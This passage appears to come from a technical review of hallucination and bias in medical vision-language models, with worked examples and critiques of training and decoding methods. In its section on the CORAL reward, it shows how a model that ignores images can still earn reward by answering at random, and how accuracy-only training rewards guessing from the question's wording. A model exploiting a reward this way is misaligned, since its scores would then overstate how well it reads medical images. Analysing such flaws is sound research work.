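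The gap between medical and general benchmarks is probably exaggerated, for two reasons. First, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored only 56.5% on the medical questions, and losing all the benefit of the image lowered its score by between 13 and 22 points, so it had much less to lose than a model that does well on everyday photographs. Second, the replacement images may not change the right answer. The procedure described for CORAL's training data requires a hard negative to have a different recorded answer, but that answer is to the other image's own question. A film paired with "Is there an effusion?" and "yes" could be replaced by one paired with "Is this a CT scan?" and "no", which might also show an effusion. Some training pairs have a similarity of 1.00, so they may be the same image attached to two questions. If the test images came from the same procedure, a model that kept its answer was sometimes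 right to do so. Gu and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing each replacement by hand to fit a particular option.

### From ignoring the image to hallucinating

Even a sound test of whether a model uses the image doesn't predict how often it will hallucinate. Suppose that of 1,000 hospital films, 20 show a pneumothorax, 30 show a chest drain, and 12 show both. One model ignores the film and always writes "no pneumothorax". Another reports a pneumothorax whenever it detects a drain.

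| Model | Correct reports | Fabrications | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the film | 980 | 0 | 20 |
| Looks for a drain | 974 | 18 | 8 |

Removing the image doesn't change the answers of the model that ignores it, which never fabricates the finding but omits every case. The model that relies on drains would pass this removal test because its answers depend completely on the image, yet it still fabricates 18 findings. The test doesn't show which part of the image a model used. Hiding individual regions, as *SHOVIR* does for report generators, comes closer to showing this.

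Real benchmarks contain cues like the drain. Wang and colleagues removed arrows, circles and similar marks from 200 images without changing the medical content. Accuracy fell by 3.75 points for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B but barely changed for GPT-5.4 and MedGemma-27B. A new hospital film has no arrow pointing to the disease, so a model that depends on such marks will do worse there than on the benchmark.

Multiple-choice questions also differ from reports, in which the model has to decide what to mention. Gu and colleagues found that GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by 14 points on the NEJM questions and by 7 on VQA-RAD. But when the models wrote reports for MIMIC-CXR films, GPT-5's RadGraph-F1 score was 0.140, below GPT-4o's 0.153 and the 0.273 of MedVERSA, a specialist medical model. These scores partly depend on whether a report covers the same points as the radiologist's, so they don't show which model fabricated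 more. To find that out, researchers would have to count the fabricated and omitted findings in the reports each model writes from the real film and from an altered one.

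## Debiasing by changing the data or the training

Training a model on more medical images does not, alone, reliably remedy hallucination. On MedVH, a 2024 benchmark, medical models often hallucinated more than general-purpose ones. The benchmark had only about 2,000 examples and mainly tested whether a model detected that a question mentioned an object or disease the image did not show.

Later results don't support this as a general rule. *MedHallTune* (Yan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 general and 14 medical open models on 200 images. About half the questions contained a false premise, such as a mass that was not in the image, and the rest asked about real features. GPT-4o scored the clinical accuracy of each answer from 1 to 10.

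| Models | Real features | False premises |
|---|---|---|
| 12 general models | 6.01 | 4.36 |
| 14 medical models | 5.57 | 4.41 |
| 9 medical models, without the "early" ones | 6.33 | 4.81 |

Yan and colleagues attribute the low medical average to five early models, and the last row shows the averages without them. But the five include MedGemma, from 2025, while the other nine include LLaVA-Med, first released in 2023, so age doesn't separate the two groups. Excluding the weakest medical models while keeping the weakest general ones also favours the medical models in the comparison. The best scores on false premises were close, at 5.09 for a medical model and 4.99 for a general one.

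Thirteen of the 14 medical models still scored lower on false premises than on real features. This is unsurprising if medical training keeps the usual objective and adds data with its own biases. MedGemma, for example, outperformed its general-purpose base model on typical anatomy but not on atypical anatomy. Researchers have therefore tried changing which examples a model learns from, how much each example counts, and the training objective.

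### Breaking up findings that appear together

In *Rethinking Radiology Report Generation via Causal Inspired Counterfactual Augmentation*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to weaken the co-occurrence of conditions by creating training examples that lack it. In MIMIC-CXR, they found that 46.3% of reports with a pneumothorax also describe a pleural effusion, compared with 15.9% of reports without a pneumothorax. Their claim that the two conditions have no causal link is too strong, because draining an effusion can cause a pneumothorax and an injury can cause both. But a model that infers one condition from the other will still be wrong about patients who have only one.

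Their method for the image, Prototype-based Counterfactual Sample Synthesis (P-CSS), works on a grid of 49 regions:

- A classifier learns which regions matter most for each finding.
- For a given training example, P-CSS picks a finding at random and blanks its regions.
- It deletes the sentence about that finding from the report. If the sentence also covers other findings, it blanks their regions too.

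An example with both conditions can thus become an example of effusion alone. A companion method, Cube, shuffles the sentences of the report to target a separate source of co-occurrence, their habitual order.

Song and colleagues trained five report generators on the original data for 20 passes, then on the altered data for another ten. The table compares the reports' findings with the radiologists'.

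| Model | Precision, original | Precision, P-CSS and Cube | Recall, original | Recall, P-CSS and Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show-Tell | 0.172 | 0.187 | 0.370 | 0.387 |
| Top-Down | 0.151 | 0.179 | 0.339 | 0.383 |
| Transformer | 0.230 | 0.253 | 0.407 | 0.435 |
| R2Gen | 0.302 | 0.331 | 0.464 | 0.479 |
| R2GenCMN | 0.282 | 0.306 | 0.451 | 0.471 |

Precision and recall (the share of real findings that the model reports) improved slightly for every model, which means relatively fewer fabrications and omissions. Extra training could explain some of the improvement, so a fair control would also give the original models ten more passes over the unaltered data.

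These totals don't show whether errors caused by co-occurrence became less frequent. Testing that would require comparing false reports of effusion on films with and without a pneumothorax. P-CSS may also leave the link intact, because the classifier that chooses the regions may have learned shortcuts itself. If the classifier associates pneumothorax with the usual position of a drain, P-CSS removes the drain and the sentence together, so the model is never trained on a drain without a pneumothorax.

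The regions for a finding appear to be the same on every film, because they come from the classifier's learned weights. If a pneumothorax lies outside those regions, it remains visible after the sentence describing it is removed, which teaches the model to omit the finding. The rise in recall suggests that this was not the main effect. Even so, altering a quarter of the examples worked better than altering more.

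Shuffling makes the generated wording less like the radiologist's. With Cube alone, Show-Tell's single-word score on BLEU, which counts short word sequences shared with the radiologist's report, fell from 0.218 to 0.188. Using both methods raised it to 0.227. Shuffling also assumes that sentence order carries no meaning, which is mostly true of a chest report but not of a sentence like "this has increased".

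### Giving rare findings more weight

Removing examples of co-occurrence does little for rare findings. Gu and colleagues addressed rarity in *SURE-Med*, the system that filters earlier reports, by changing how much each sentence counts in the training loss. Software identifies the sentences that describe a finding as present or uncertain, and each gets a weight set by its rarest finding. Training then adds twice the weighted loss to the ordinary loss.

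| Sentence | Weight in the added loss | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| No positive or uncertain finding | 0 | 1.00 |
| Finding with at least 20,000 training examples | 0.55 | 2.10 |
| Finding with 8,000 to 20,000 | 0.775 | 2.55 |
| Finding with fewer than 8,000 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

A sentence about a rare finding therefore counts three times as much as a normal sentence but only 1.4 times as much as a sentence about a common finding. The change mostly favours reporting disease of any kind, rather than rare findings in particular.

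A simplified calculation shows what this does to the output. Suppose that a finding is present on a share q of films that look alike, and that mentioning it carries weight w while leaving it out carries weight 1. The average loss is

L = − w q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

where p is the model's probability of mentioning the finding. It is lowest when

p / (1 − p) = w × q / (1 − q)

so the weight multiplies the odds. With w = 3, the model favours mentioning a finding once its true probability exceeds 25%, instead of 50%. The rare finding in the earlier decoding example, with a probability of 30% on each of 100 films, would then go from no mentions to 100, which replaces 30 omissions with 70 fabrications. The film is no easier to read than before, so this part of the gain comes from accepting more fabrications in return for fewer omissions.

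The results on MIMIC-CXR fit this account. Adding the weights to the rest of the system raised recall from 0.425 to 0.516 and lowered precision from 0.540 to 0.527. If those scores were calculated over all findings pooled together, then for every 1,000 findings actually present, the system correctly reported 91 more and falsely reported about 100 more.

Gu and colleagues also tested the grading by rarity on its own, against a version that gave every finding the maximum weight. The F1 score more than doubled for consolidation and for a group of uncommon pleural abnormalities, and barely changed or fell slightly for common findings such as an enlarged heart. This is better evidence than the overall scores that rarity matters. But doubling is a surprisingly large effect for a 1.4-fold difference in weight, and scores for rare findings depend on few patients, so the result needs checking with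 repeated training runs.

### Training on questions with false premises

A model can also fabricate a finding because the user's question presupposes it. Yan and colleagues built MedHallTune to train and test models on this problem. They took more than 100,000 images from medical journal articles and had GPT-4o write about 518,000 questions with a false premise and 509,000 without one. The false-premise questions mention an absent object, give a real structure the wrong attribute, or rely on false medical knowledge, and the training answers correct the mistake. GPT-4o then compared each answer with the figure's original caption, and the team discarded the 7.3% that failed.

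They then trained five models on these examples. Clinical accuracy is again GPT-4o's score from 1 to 10.

| Model | Real features, before | Real features, after | False premises, before | False premises, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med v1.5 7B | 6.28 | 6.67 | 5.03 | 5.92 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 6.12 | 6.17 | 4.28 | 5.29 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 5.95 | 6.56 | 4.21 | 4.68 |
| InternVL 1.5 4B | 6.02 | 6.61 | 4.25 | 5.01 |
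| InternVL 2.5 8B | 6.03 | 6.49 | 4.82 | 4.97 |

All five models also improved in the first two columns of scores, which matter because a model that had learned to deny everything could easily reject more false premises. The questions about real features prevent blanket denial, because GPT-4o was instructed to write them with the answer "yes" where possible.

That design may introduce a new shortcut. If the correct answer is usually "yes" for questions about real features and "no" for questions with a false premise, a model can learn to tell them apart by their wording. For example, one question with a false premise ends "suggests they are infected, right?", while a question about a real feature is simply whether a large cyst is visible. Training a text-only model on the same questions would show how well it can predict the answers from the wording alone, as it did for multiple-choice questions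 about chest X-rays.

GPT-4o wrote both the training answers and the reference answers, and it also scored the results. A model trained on its answers could therefore score higher partly because it had adopted GPT-4o's style. Medical students checked the test set under doctors' supervision, which makes wrong reference answers less likely but wouldn't remove a scoring bias toward that style. A better test would have independent doctors score the same answers without knowing which model wrote them.

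MedHallTune also does not measure most omissions. A question that names a real cyst can show whether a model denies it, but when writing a radiology report, the model has to detect and mention the cyst without being asked about it.

### Making each input predict the diagnosis

A language prior in the training questions does less harm if the model must also learn to interpret the image alone. Gu and colleagues designed *UniMod* to force this in models that receive both an image and a clinical note, where ordinary joint training leaves the image pathway undertrained. *UniMod* adds a separate prediction from each input:

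L = L_both + L_image + L_text + λ₂ L_cross + λ₃ L_within

The first three terms are cross-entropy losses for predictions from both inputs together, from the image alone, and from the text alone. If the note gives the right answer but the image pathway doesn't, L_image is still high, so training keeps changing the image pathway. *UniMod* keeps these predictions separate by blocking the exchange of information between image and text until the final step, which combines them.

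The other two terms are alignment losses. L_cross is the squared distance between a patient's image vector and text vector, so lowering it makes the two representations more similar. Within one type of input, L_within draws together the vectors of patients with the same diagnosis and separates those of patients with different diagnoses. The method adjusts λ₂ and λ₃ during training.

The table gives the AUC for glaucoma, using InternVL2.5-8B as the base model in every case.

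| Input at test time | Ordinary joint training | UniMod | Trained on that input only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph and note | 0.716 | 0.850 | n/a |
| Photograph | 0.627 | 0.736 | 0.734 |
| Note | 0.703 | 0.813 | 0.814 |

*UniMod* classifies photographs about as well as a model trained on photographs alone. It therefore removes the damage that joint training did to the image pathway, but does not make that pathway better than image-only training would. The gain comes from combining the inputs, since the combined score of 0.850 is well above the score for either input alone. For pleural effusion, the combined score was 0.966, barely above the 0.961 from reports alone, as expected when the report already describes the X-ray.

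The contribution of each part of the method is less clear. Removing either alignment loss lowered the glaucoma score to between 0.835 and 0.838. Gu and colleagues also replaced the separate predictions with an older technique that slows learning from the dominant input, and report a score of 0.849 for that version and 0.857 for the full model. But they give the full model's score as 0.850 elsewhere, so the difference of 0.008 is weak evidence that the separate predictions are better.

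Predicting from the image alone also doesn't ensure that the model uses signs of disease. It could lower L_image just as well by using a drain or a hospital's contrast setting. L_cross may encourage the model to use such cues, because the note contains facts that the image doesn't show. The image pathway can match the note's vector only by using whatever in the image correlates with those facts. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests show which input the model depends on but not which cues within it are spurious. Their model also answers only yes or no, so their results don't show whether the training would reduce hallucinations in a written report.

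### Causal intervention and the front-door formula

*Cross-Modal Causal Intervention for Medical Report Generation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method meant to remove spurious cues without naming them in advance. *Cross-Modal Causal Representation Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses that method as one stage of a system called CMCRL.

Their argument concerns confounders, which are common causes that make two things correlate even if neither affects the other. In their example, most training films have a normal heart and no effusion, so a model can learn to write "no effusion" whenever the heart looks normal. It then omits the effusion when a patient with a normal heart has one.

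In their notation, X is the film, Y is the report and Z is the confounder. An ordinary model learns

P(Y | X) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z | X)

and the final factor lets the film's features bring the confounder into the prediction. If one could observe Z, one could replace P(z | X) with its overall frequency, P(z), which breaks that connection. But nobody has recorded everything that influences both films and reports.

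The front-door adjustment avoids measuring Z by using a mediator, M, something through which the film affects the report. Its formula is

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(x′) P(Y | x′, m)

The notation do(X = x) means setting the film to x by intervention, so that Z no longer influences which film appears. The outer sum runs over the mediator values that the film produces. For each mediator value, the inner sum gives the probability of the report that follows, averaged over all kinds of film in their usual proportions.

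Suppose that 80% of films show a normal heart and 20% an enlarged one, and that M records whether there is fluid beside the lung. Among films with fluid, past reports mention an effusion for 60% of those with a normal heart and 95% of those with an enlarged heart. An ordinary model reproduces these two percentages. The inner sum replaces both with

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95% = 67%

After the adjustment, the state of the heart no longer changes the answer once fluid is visible. This helps the patient with a normal heart, but it lowers the probability for the patient with an enlarged heart from 95% to 67%. If heart failure really makes effusion more likely, the adjustment has discarded useful evidence.

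The formula is exact only under certain assumptions:

- Everything in the film that affects the report does so through M.
- No hidden cause affects both the film and M.
- Apart from causes that act through the film, no hidden cause affects both M and the report.

These assumptions concern causes that the data do not record, so the data can't confirm them. For example, an effect of the film on the report that bypasses M can produce the same observed frequencies as a hidden cause of both. Accepting the formula therefore means accepting a causal diagram drawn from outside knowledge.

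The formula also requires examples of every mediator value with every kind of film, which one can check. The two-heart example meets this requirement. But a neural network calculates M from the film, so each film has only one value of M. No reports show what would follow if the same film had another value, so the network has to extrapolate.

Chen and colleagues approximate the mediator with two modules. The visual module selects the six image patches that receive the most attention in each attention head and combines them with a coarser summary of the whole film. The linguistic module compares the selected patches with every word in the vocabulary and uses the result to correct for large differences in word frequency. Finally, they move the averaging inside the calculation of word probabilities, which makes the averaging practical but no longer exact.

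This only loosely follows the formula. The patches with the most attention could include a drain, since the network learned where to attend from the same biased data. The last part of the network also receives the film's original features along with the mediators, so information can bypass the mediators. It is safer to describe the modules as an architecture inspired by front-door adjustment than as a calculation that removes confounding.

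On MIMIC-CXR, CMCRL had a precision of 0.489, a recall of 0.340 and an F1 score of 0.401. Chen and colleagues compare that F1 score with 0.373 for DCL, the best earlier system in their table. But DCL's precision and recall, 0.471 and 0.352, give an F1 of 0.403, so the published scores were evidently averaged differently. CMCRL's lead disappears when both scores are calculated the same way. CMCRL fabricated a slightly smaller share of its findings than DCL but omitted slightly more of the true ones.

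These scores also don't test the causal claim, because the training and test films come from the same hospital and share its confounders. A more direct test would use films with an effusion and a normal heart, the case that motivates the method.

### Rewarding answers that change with the image

CORAL, the model from Zafar and colleagues (July 2026), learns from a direct test of whether the image matters. It starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and uses reinforcement learning. For each training question, the method finds a "hard negative", a similar image with a different recorded answer, and asks the same question about both images. The reward is

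r = 1 (if the answer to the real image is correct) + 0.5 (if the answer changes for the hard negative)

| Answer to the real image | Answer changes | Answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | 0 |

The training method samples eight answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If only accuracy were rewarded, a question that the model always gets right from the text would provide no further signal, because all eight answers would earn the same reward. The added half point still favours answers that depend on the image.

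However, the reward doesn't depend on whether the new answer is right for the new image. Some hard negatives may show the same finding as the original, and a model that correctly repeats its answer then loses half a point.

A model that ignores both images can also earn part of the bonus if the training samples its answers independently. Suppose "yes" is correct for 60% of a group of similar questions. Always answering "yes" earns an average of 0.60. Answering "yes" at random 60% of the time is correct in only 52% of cases, but two such answers differ in 48% of cases, so the average reward is 0.52 + 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.76. Ignoring the images is still a poor strategy, because a model that reads every image correctly can earn 1.5, but the reward does not rule it out.

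Zafar and colleagues tested CORAL on 100 questions from each of four datasets.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | CORAL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, real image | 56.5% | 63.3% |
| Accuracy, shuffled image | 43.8% | 46.8% |
| Accuracy, grey image | 43.5% | 51.0% |
| Accuracy, no image | 34.5% | 50.8% |
| Same answer after shuffling | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Visual Hallucination Rate | 14.0% | 6.0% |

Accuracy rose by 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 12.5). The Visual Hallucination Rate, the share of questions a model gets wrong with the real image but right with a shuffled one, fell by 8.0 points. Zafar and colleagues present these results as evidence that the training helps, but acknowledge that CORAL does not rely fully on images.

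The other rows give reasons for doubt. CORAL's accuracy without an image rose by 16.3 points, more than twice its gain with one. Some of that rise could come from CORAL attempting questions that the original model declined to answer. But accuracy also rose with a grey image, which contains no information, and that 7.5-point gain was about the same size as the gain with the real image.

The Visual Hallucination Rate fell partly because answers changed less often. Shuffling changed 48.2% of the original model's answers and 30.2% of CORAL's. About 29% of the original model's changes were from wrong to right. If that share had stayed the same for CORAL, its rate would have fallen to 8.8%, which accounts for about 5 points of the 8-point drop.

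The same figures partly favour CORAL. When shuffling changed its answer, the original answer had been right and the new one wrong in about 75% of cases, compared with about 55% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. CORAL therefore depended on the image less often, but that dependence was more often useful. CORAL's short answers may also vary less by chance than the original model's long reasoning, which would remove many changes that had little to do with the image.

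Training rewards CORAL for changing its answer when given a hard negative, but the main results don't include how often it does so. A model could learn to respond to similar images but remain insensitive to shuffled ones, and that rate would help to distinguish this from a failure to learn the intended behaviour.

Three of the four test datasets (PathVQA, PMC-VQA and SLAKE) also supplied training pairs. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge this overlap but don't say whether any individual questions appear in both the training and test sets.

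| Test dataset | Training pairs | Change in accuracy | Change in Visual Hallucination Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-VQA | 2,000 | +15 points | +1 point |
| SLAKE | 416 | +11 points | −7 points |
| PathVQA | 3,362 | −5 points | −12 points |
| VQA-RAD | 0 | +6 points | −14 points |

VQA-RAD is the fairest test. Accuracy on it rose, but the confidence interval for the gain runs from −6 to 18 points, so the gain could be due to chance. The fall in the Visual Hallucination Rate on VQA-RAD is clearer. Accuracy rose significantly only on PMC-VQA, where the Visual Hallucination Rate did not fall, so the two improvements did not come from the same questions.

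The two other versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B were trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded only accuracy, with no bonus for changing the answer. They also gained far more without an image than with one. The version trained on text questions gained 12.5 points without an image and none with one, and the version trained on questions with images gained 20.3 and 2.3 points. A correct guess from the wording earns the same accuracy reward as a correct reading of the image, so including images in training does not ensure that the model uses them.

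With the real image, CORAL gained more than either of these models, and it kept a larger advantage over its results with shuffled images. But CORAL was also trained on different data, which could have caused both differences. Training a model on CORAL's 5,778 pairs with the bonus set to zero would show what the bonus contributes.

### Testing at other hospitals and on rare findings

The evaluations differ too much for a ranking of the methods by score. The table compares what they tested.

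| Method | Another hospital's data | Rare findings | Fabrications and omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-CSS and Cube | Yes, Indiana films without retraining | Not separately | Both, through precision and recall |
| Rarity weights in SURE-Med | Only for the whole system | Yes, F1 for each finding | Both; omissions fell and fabrications rose |
| MedHallTune | Journal images, with no hospital comparison | Not separately | Mainly accepting false premises |
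| UniMod | No | Five common findings in its widest test | Missed and false diagnoses, but no reports |
| CMCRL | Retrained for the Indiana films | Not separately | Both, through precision and recall |
| CORAL | VQA-RAD, a dataset outside its training pairs | No | Neither, only right and wrong answers |

Song and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of transfer. On 791 films from Indiana, P-CSS and Cube raised recall from 0.509 to 0.549 and precision from 0.530 to 0.535. The model omitted fewer findings, but the share of its reported findings that were fabricated hardly changed. Since the paper reports only scores for all findings combined, the improvement could come entirely from common ones.

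*SURE-Med* also did well on Indiana films without retraining, with a recall of 0.484 and a precision of 0.456. But that test combined the weights with a 7-billion-parameter language model, extra chest views and the filter for earlier reports. Running the same test without the weights would show whether their benefit on rare findings holds at another hospital. This is worth checking because most of the retrained classifier's gains in the RoentMod study shrank on Spanish films.

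Transfer is also a stricter test of the causal explanation than another score on MIMIC-CXR. At a hospital where two findings occur together as often as in the training data, a model can predict one from the other and usually be right, so removing that shortcut may lower its score even if it reads films better. On a test set where the findings occur together at a different rate, relying on the shortcut would lower the score instead.

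## Debiasing when the model generates its answer

A hospital that buys a finished model usually can't retrain it. Some methods therefore leave the bias in the model and correct its output. They estimate how the model would answer without the relevant evidence, usually by hiding or damaging the image, and use that estimate to adjust the normal answer. Other methods used at this stage take a vote among several models or warn a model about rare anatomy, but they don't estimate the bias.

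The correction changes the logits, which are the scores a VLM gives every candidate word before it picks one. The difference between two words' logits is the log odds of one against the other, so subtracting logits is the same as dividing odds. We can therefore use Bayes' rule in its odds form to see what each method removes.

### Subtracting the answer to the question alone

Ye and colleagues built SLAKE-CP so that the usual answer to a question differs between training and testing. In 2024 they also proposed a model called MedCFVQA, whose causal graph has four parts: the question q, the image v, the knowledge k that combines them, and the answer a. The intended path runs from q and v through k to a. Direct paths also run from v to a and from q to a, and the path from q to a is the language prior.

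MedCFVQA has a separate branch for each route to the answer, and it learns the bias during training. At test time, it scores the possible answers twice. The first set of scores uses the question and the image. The second, counterfactual set keeps the question but replaces the image with learned placeholder vectors and omits k. MedCFVQA then subtracts the second set from the first.

Suppose a model receives a healthy scan and the question "Are there abnormalities in this image?"

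| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Question and image | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Question alone | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Difference | −0.5 | 0.5 |

With the image and the question, "yes" leads by 2.0, a probability of 88%. With the question alone, it leads by 3.0, so the image moved the model towards "no", but not far enough to change the answer. After the subtraction, "no" leads by 1.0.

| Test set | Conventional model | MedCFVQA |
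|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | 0.851 | 0.892 |
| SLAKE-CP | 0.337 | 0.430 |
| RadVQA | 0.563 | 0.574 |
| RadVQA-CP | 0.735 | 0.755 |

Most of the benefit is on SLAKE-CP, as expected if the method removes a language prior, but the gain there varies by question type. Accuracy rose from 0.504 to 0.697 on questions about the imaging method and from 0 to 0.208 on questions about position. On questions about the plane of the scan, it rose from 0 to 0.028, which Ye and colleagues count as a success although accuracy remained very low. On colour questions, it fell from 0.25 to 0.

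Colour accuracy rose from 0.25 to 0.667 on ordinary SLAKE, so the fall may come from a handful of questions. It could also come from over-correction. *Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020), which developed the method for everyday photographs, separates "bad" language bias, such as assuming that bananas are yellow, from "good" language context, such as knowing that "what color" calls for a colour. Its version of the method is designed to keep the context. Plain subtraction removes both, so the model can answer a colour question with something that isn't a colour.

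The 4.1-point gain in accuracy on ordinary SLAKE is harder to explain, because that test set has the same skew as the training set and removing the prior should lower accuracy. Training with separate branches may have helped by itself. When Niu and colleagues tested this for one of their models, accuracy on a re-split test rose from 37.09% to 48.27% after training with the extra branches but ignoring them at test time, and to 55.05% with the subtraction. About 60% of the improvement therefore came from the training. Ye and colleagues don't report the same comparison for MedCFVQA, so it is unknown how much of its gain comes from subtraction.

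A model can also score well on a re-split test by overcorrecting. If the most common training answer is usually wrong in the test, the model gains accuracy by avoiding that answer, whatever the image shows. In the same experiment by Niu and colleagues, accuracy rose from about 41% to 91% on yes-or-no questions, but only from 12% to 22% on counting questions. On a test set with ordinary answer frequencies, the model's overall accuracy fell by about two points.

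### Contrasting the image with a damaged copy

Most report generators have no question-only branch. Contrastive decoding gets a similar estimate by running the same model twice for every word, once normally and once in a condition meant to bring out hallucinations. *HTDC* (2026) lists several such conditions, including a distorted image, a disturbed instruction and the language model alone. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) uses a distorted image:

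new score = (1 + α) × score with the original image − α × score with the distorted image

α is often set to 1. VCD also drops every word whose probability is below some fraction of the top word's, often a tenth. This plausibility constraint keeps the subtraction from favoring implausible words.

VCD is a milder correction than MedCFVQA's. If the distorted image gave the question-only scores in the example, "yes" would score 2 × 3.0 − 3.5 = 2.5 and "no" 2 × 1.0 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the answer would still be "yes". In general, if the distortion destroys all the evidence in the image, the new log odds are

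(1 + α)(log prior odds + log likelihood ratio) − α log prior odds = log prior odds + (1 + α) log likelihood ratio

With α = 1, VCD keeps the prior and counts the image evidence twice. MedCFVQA's subtraction counts the evidence once and drops the prior.

Neither correction removes a shortcut in the image. Suppose a model writes "pneumothorax" because it detects a chest drain. Noise that hides the drain lowers the probability of that word, so VCD treats the word as supported by the image and raises its score. If a large effusion remains visible through the noise, VCD barely raises the score of the word "effusion".

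The plausibility constraint makes the evidence for VCD harder to interpret. In general-purpose models, *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) found that the gains in free-form text came from the constraint, which makes sampling more like greedy decoding, and not from the contrast. An improvement over ordinary sampling is therefore weak evidence for contrastive decoding. A fair test would also compare VCD with greedy decoding and with sampling that uses the constraint but no contrast. In radiology, greedy decoding tends to drop uncommon clinical terms, so a method that resembles it could reduce fabrications by omitting more.

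Kolli, Dukre and colleagues (2026), in *VGS-Decoding*, replace the subtraction with a bounded score for each word:

VGS = (P₁ − P₂) / (P₁ + P₂)

P₁ is a word's probability with the original image, and P₂ is its probability with a noisy one. The method multiplies P₁ by 1 + VGS and then rescales the probabilities. If a word's probability falls from 0.30 to 0.10 when the image is noisy, its VGS is 0.5 and the multiplication raises P₁ to 0.45. If another word's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.60, its VGS is −0.2 and P₁ drops to 0.32, so the first word is now more likely. No word's probability can more than double before rescaling, which limits the damage from a bad estimate. The drain problem remains because the score measures dependence on the image as a whole.

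### When the prior is right

The main objection to these methods is that a prior may be accurate. If effusions are uncommon among a hospital's patients, a model that is less likely to report them is using good information, and subtracting the prior removes that information.

Suppose 10% of training films show an effusion, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. The image evidence favours an effusion by 4 to 1 on 80% of the films that have one and on 20% of those that don't. On the rest, it counts against an effusion by 4 to 1. A calibrated model never reports an effusion, because its odds never exceed 4 to 9. MedCFVQA's subtraction removes the prior and leaves only the likelihood ratio, so the model reports an effusion whenever the evidence favours one. VCD with α = 1 makes the same decisions here, because it squares the likelihood ratio, which gives odds of 16 to 9 when the evidence favours an effusion.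 The table gives the errors on 1,000 films at three hospitals.

| Films with an effusion | Fabrications, uncorrected | Omissions, uncorrected | Fabrications, corrected | Omissions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, as in training | 0 | 100 | 180 | 20 |
| 200 | 0 | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| 500 | 0 | 500 | 100 | 100 |

The correction doubles the number of errors at a hospital like the one in the training data. It leaves the number unchanged at a prevalence of 20% and reduces it above that. Even at 10%, the correction could be worth having if an omission is more than 2.25 times as harmful as a fabrication, but developers can get that benefit more directly by lowering the threshold for reporting.

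The defence that a report should describe the film and leave prevalence to the doctor works only if the system passes on the strength of the image evidence. A flat statement such as "there is an effusion" needs a threshold, and at a prevalence of 10% the corrected model's reports of an effusion would be wrong 69% of the time.

The defence is much stronger when the prior is an accident of the dataset, like SLAKE's 59 to 1, because there is no reason to keep that ratio. But subtracting it completely assumes that "yes" and "no" are equally common where the model is used, which is also a guess. If the local odds are known, it's better to replace the training odds with them, which changes nothing when the two are equal.

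The text-only score can also reflect evidence about the patient, not just prevalence. If the prompt includes a history of heart failure, that history affects the score, and subtracting the score removes that evidence too. Computing the score from the question alone, without the image or the history, would avoid this.

All of these calculations depend on the reference run giving a good estimate of the prior, and a bad estimate can give worse results than no correction. Niu and colleagues tried three assumptions about the scores a model should give when an input is missing. The uncorrected model scored 38.46% on the re-split test. In one configuration, treating every answer as equally likely raised the score to 55.05%, using the training frequencies gave 38.06%, and learning the scores freely lowered it to 27.52%.

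### Correcting words with an expert classifier

Clinical Contrastive Decoding, the method in *CCD* (formally published in July 2026), uses a second model to correct the report generator. This model, an expert classifier, takes the chest X-ray and outputs a probability for each of the 14 CheXpert labels. The method then uses these probabilities to adjust the generator's word scores in two stages.

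The first stage adds every label with a probability above 0.5 to the prompt, in an instruction to attend to those findings. The model scores the next word with and without this instruction, and the method averages the two log probabilities. For example, a word with a probability of 10% without the instruction and 40% with it gets 20%, the geometric mean, before rescaling. Despite the name, this stage doesn't subtract anything. It uses text dominance by giving the model better text to follow, and the averaging limits how closely the model follows it.

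The second stage adds a bias to the scores of the words that name a finding:

bias = log( s / (1 − s) ), limited to between −log 10 and log 10

Here s is the classifier's probability for the finding. The default settings apply half of this bias, which multiplies the word's odds by the square root of the classifier's odds. A probability of 0.9 triples the word's odds, and the cap limits the increase to a factor of about 3.2. But the bias is applied to the finding's name, so it makes "effusion" more likely after "no pleural" as well as after "there is an". Earlier words mostly determine whether the report affirms or denies the finding.

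The main measure is RadGraph-F1. Software extracts anatomical sites, observations and the relations between them (such as an opacity located in the left lung) from the generated report and the radiologist's report, and the F1 score measures how much the two sets overlap. On MIMIC-CXR, the method raised MAIRA-2's RadGraph-F1 from 16.23 to 19.01 out of 100, a gain of 2.78 points, or the 17% reported in the abstract. The best of eleven rival methods reached 16.42, but most of the eleven did not use a trained classifier.

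| Version | RadGraph-F1 | F1 on 14 findings |
|---|---|---|
| MAIRA-2 alone | 16.23 | 10.57 |
| Second stage only | 16.71 | 12.06 |
| First stage only | 18.78 | 11.47 |
| Both stages | 19.01 | 16.02 |

The labels in the prompt account for nearly all of the RadGraph gain, while the gain in F1 score on the findings depends on both stages. The paper says the first stage addresses omissions and the second addresses fabrications, but these F1 scores combine the two errors, so they can't confirm that claim. The medical VQA test, where F1 rose from 41.49 to 45.11, can't confirm it either, because the scoring didn't penalise extra findings in an answer, so a model could score higher by naming more of them.

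The benefit also depends heavily on the report generator. The next table gives the F1 score for five common findings on MIMIC-CXR.

| Report generator | Alone | With both stages |
|---|---|---|
| MAIRA-2 | 16.14 | 27.05 |
| LLaVA-Med | 25.78 | 42.30 |
| LLaVA-Rad | 58.21 | 58.22 |
| Libra | 59.46 | 60.02 |

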